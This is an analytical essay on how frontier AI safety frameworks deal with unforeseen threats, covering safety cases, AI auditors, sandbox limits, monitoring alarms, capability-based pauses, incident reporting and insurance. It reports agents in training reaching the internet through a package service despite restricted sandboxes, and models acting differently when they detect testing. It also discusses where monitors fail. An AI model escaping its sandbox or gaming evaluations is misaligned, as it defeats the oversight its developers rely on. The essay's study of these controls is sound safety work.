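*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes three common arguments. A developer may argue that the model cannot do the harm, that controls would prevent the harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to try. The first argument depends on testing for the right abilities. The second can rely on an enforced limit, such as having no network connection, that works against threats nobody has listed. The third depends on the model behaving in unfamiliar situations as it did in familiar ones.

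OpenAI now asks for documents of this kind during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. This is partly because developers don't yet know which hazardous events to identify, a problem Feakins and colleagues raised. Omitting a threat doesn't necessarily make a safety case less persuasive.

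One useful part of the method doesn't depend on a complete list of threats. Under its governance framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgment. Those conditions serve the same purpose as the ones that must stay true for a limit to hold. If the record includes "no supporting service leads outside", an engineer about to connect a service can check whether it would break that condition.

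### Testing without a fixed script

Fixed tests let a developer compare one model with the next, but they have the same gaps as the list they came from. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report, describes how OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors to search for bad behaviour. These auditors can find weaknesses that fixed tests and ordinary use would not reveal. The results depend on how much access and computing power the auditors have, and don't show how often a problem would occur in practice. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

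Outsiders may look in places that the developer's own staff would not. ITPro reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations access to its internal models and systems, partly to find failures it "may not have anticipated". One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which is close to checking the threat list itself. Open-ended testing is probably the best way to add entries to a threat list, but neither it nor an incident log can show that the list is complete.

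### Limits and alarms that name no threat

Limits on access can stop harms that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists several arguments the company might use to show that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm. Most concern the model's abilities, its values, or the people and programs monitoring it, but one is that the surrounding system doesn't give the model the output channels it would need. That argument holds only if the developer knows all the channels.

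In May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework* stated that OpenAI ran its models by default in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. But by May 26, agents in training had reached the internet through the package service. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to most settings where people use its frontier models.

An alarm can also work when no one has identified the final harm. Under OpenAI's August rules, if a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. They don't have to know what the agent is trying to do or which risk category the activity belongs to.

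If a company runs 20,000 agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, it gets 20 false alarms a day. If staff can clear 18 of them within half an hour, they have to pause two harmless sessions. This disrupts little work, unless each pause stops a training run that uses thousands of processors. Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the amount used by the activity being monitored.

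The monitor still depends on a description of what to flag, and OpenAI's covers unauthorised access, stolen data, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. These classes are broad, so the monitor should catch many unfamiliar routes to these harms, but it could miss harm done entirely through permitted actions. Staff can also explain away a real warning, as they did in June. The new rule should make this harder by requiring them to show that the warning is false.

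A developer could instead pause for review whenever a model becomes more capable in general. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability. It suggests basing the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is:

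(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 scores 4, and one that predicts perfectly scores 1, so lower scores are better. The developer would have to stop for a review when the score fell below a chosen number, without anyone needing to predict which new danger the improvement might bring.

The measure has serious gaps. According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. People reviewing a more capable model would also still have to work out what could go wrong, though the review would at least require them to try.

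### Reporting and insurance

When a company reports an incident it didn't foresee, other companies can add that threat to their lists. ITPro describes a "wave of admissions" of similar misbehaviour after the Hugging Face attack became public. A reporting rule works best when it covers near misses as well as disasters. A rule that covered only incidents with 50 or more deaths would produce very few reports, all of them too late to help the victims. OpenAI says its incident plan has a broad scope, and that staff decide afterwards which incidents the law requires them to report.

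Insurance is a different kind of supplement. Some home insurance policies cover only listed causes, such as fire and theft, while others cover any cause except listed exclusions. The second kind of policy could pay the victims of an AI accident that nobody had foreseen. The insurer would also have a reason to demand better safeguards or charge a careless developer more, although the price would be partly a guess. Carpenter and colleagues' storytelling exercise, in which underwriters put figures on imagined catastrophes, might make that guess less arbitrary.

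But an insurer that can't price AI accidents can exclude them altogether, and every policy has a maximum payment. If a developer with $500 million of cover caused $100 billion of damage, its insurance would pay for 0.5% of the loss. Money also can't undo deaths, so insurance is better suited to unexpected, moderate accidents than to the catastrophes these frameworks were written to prevent.
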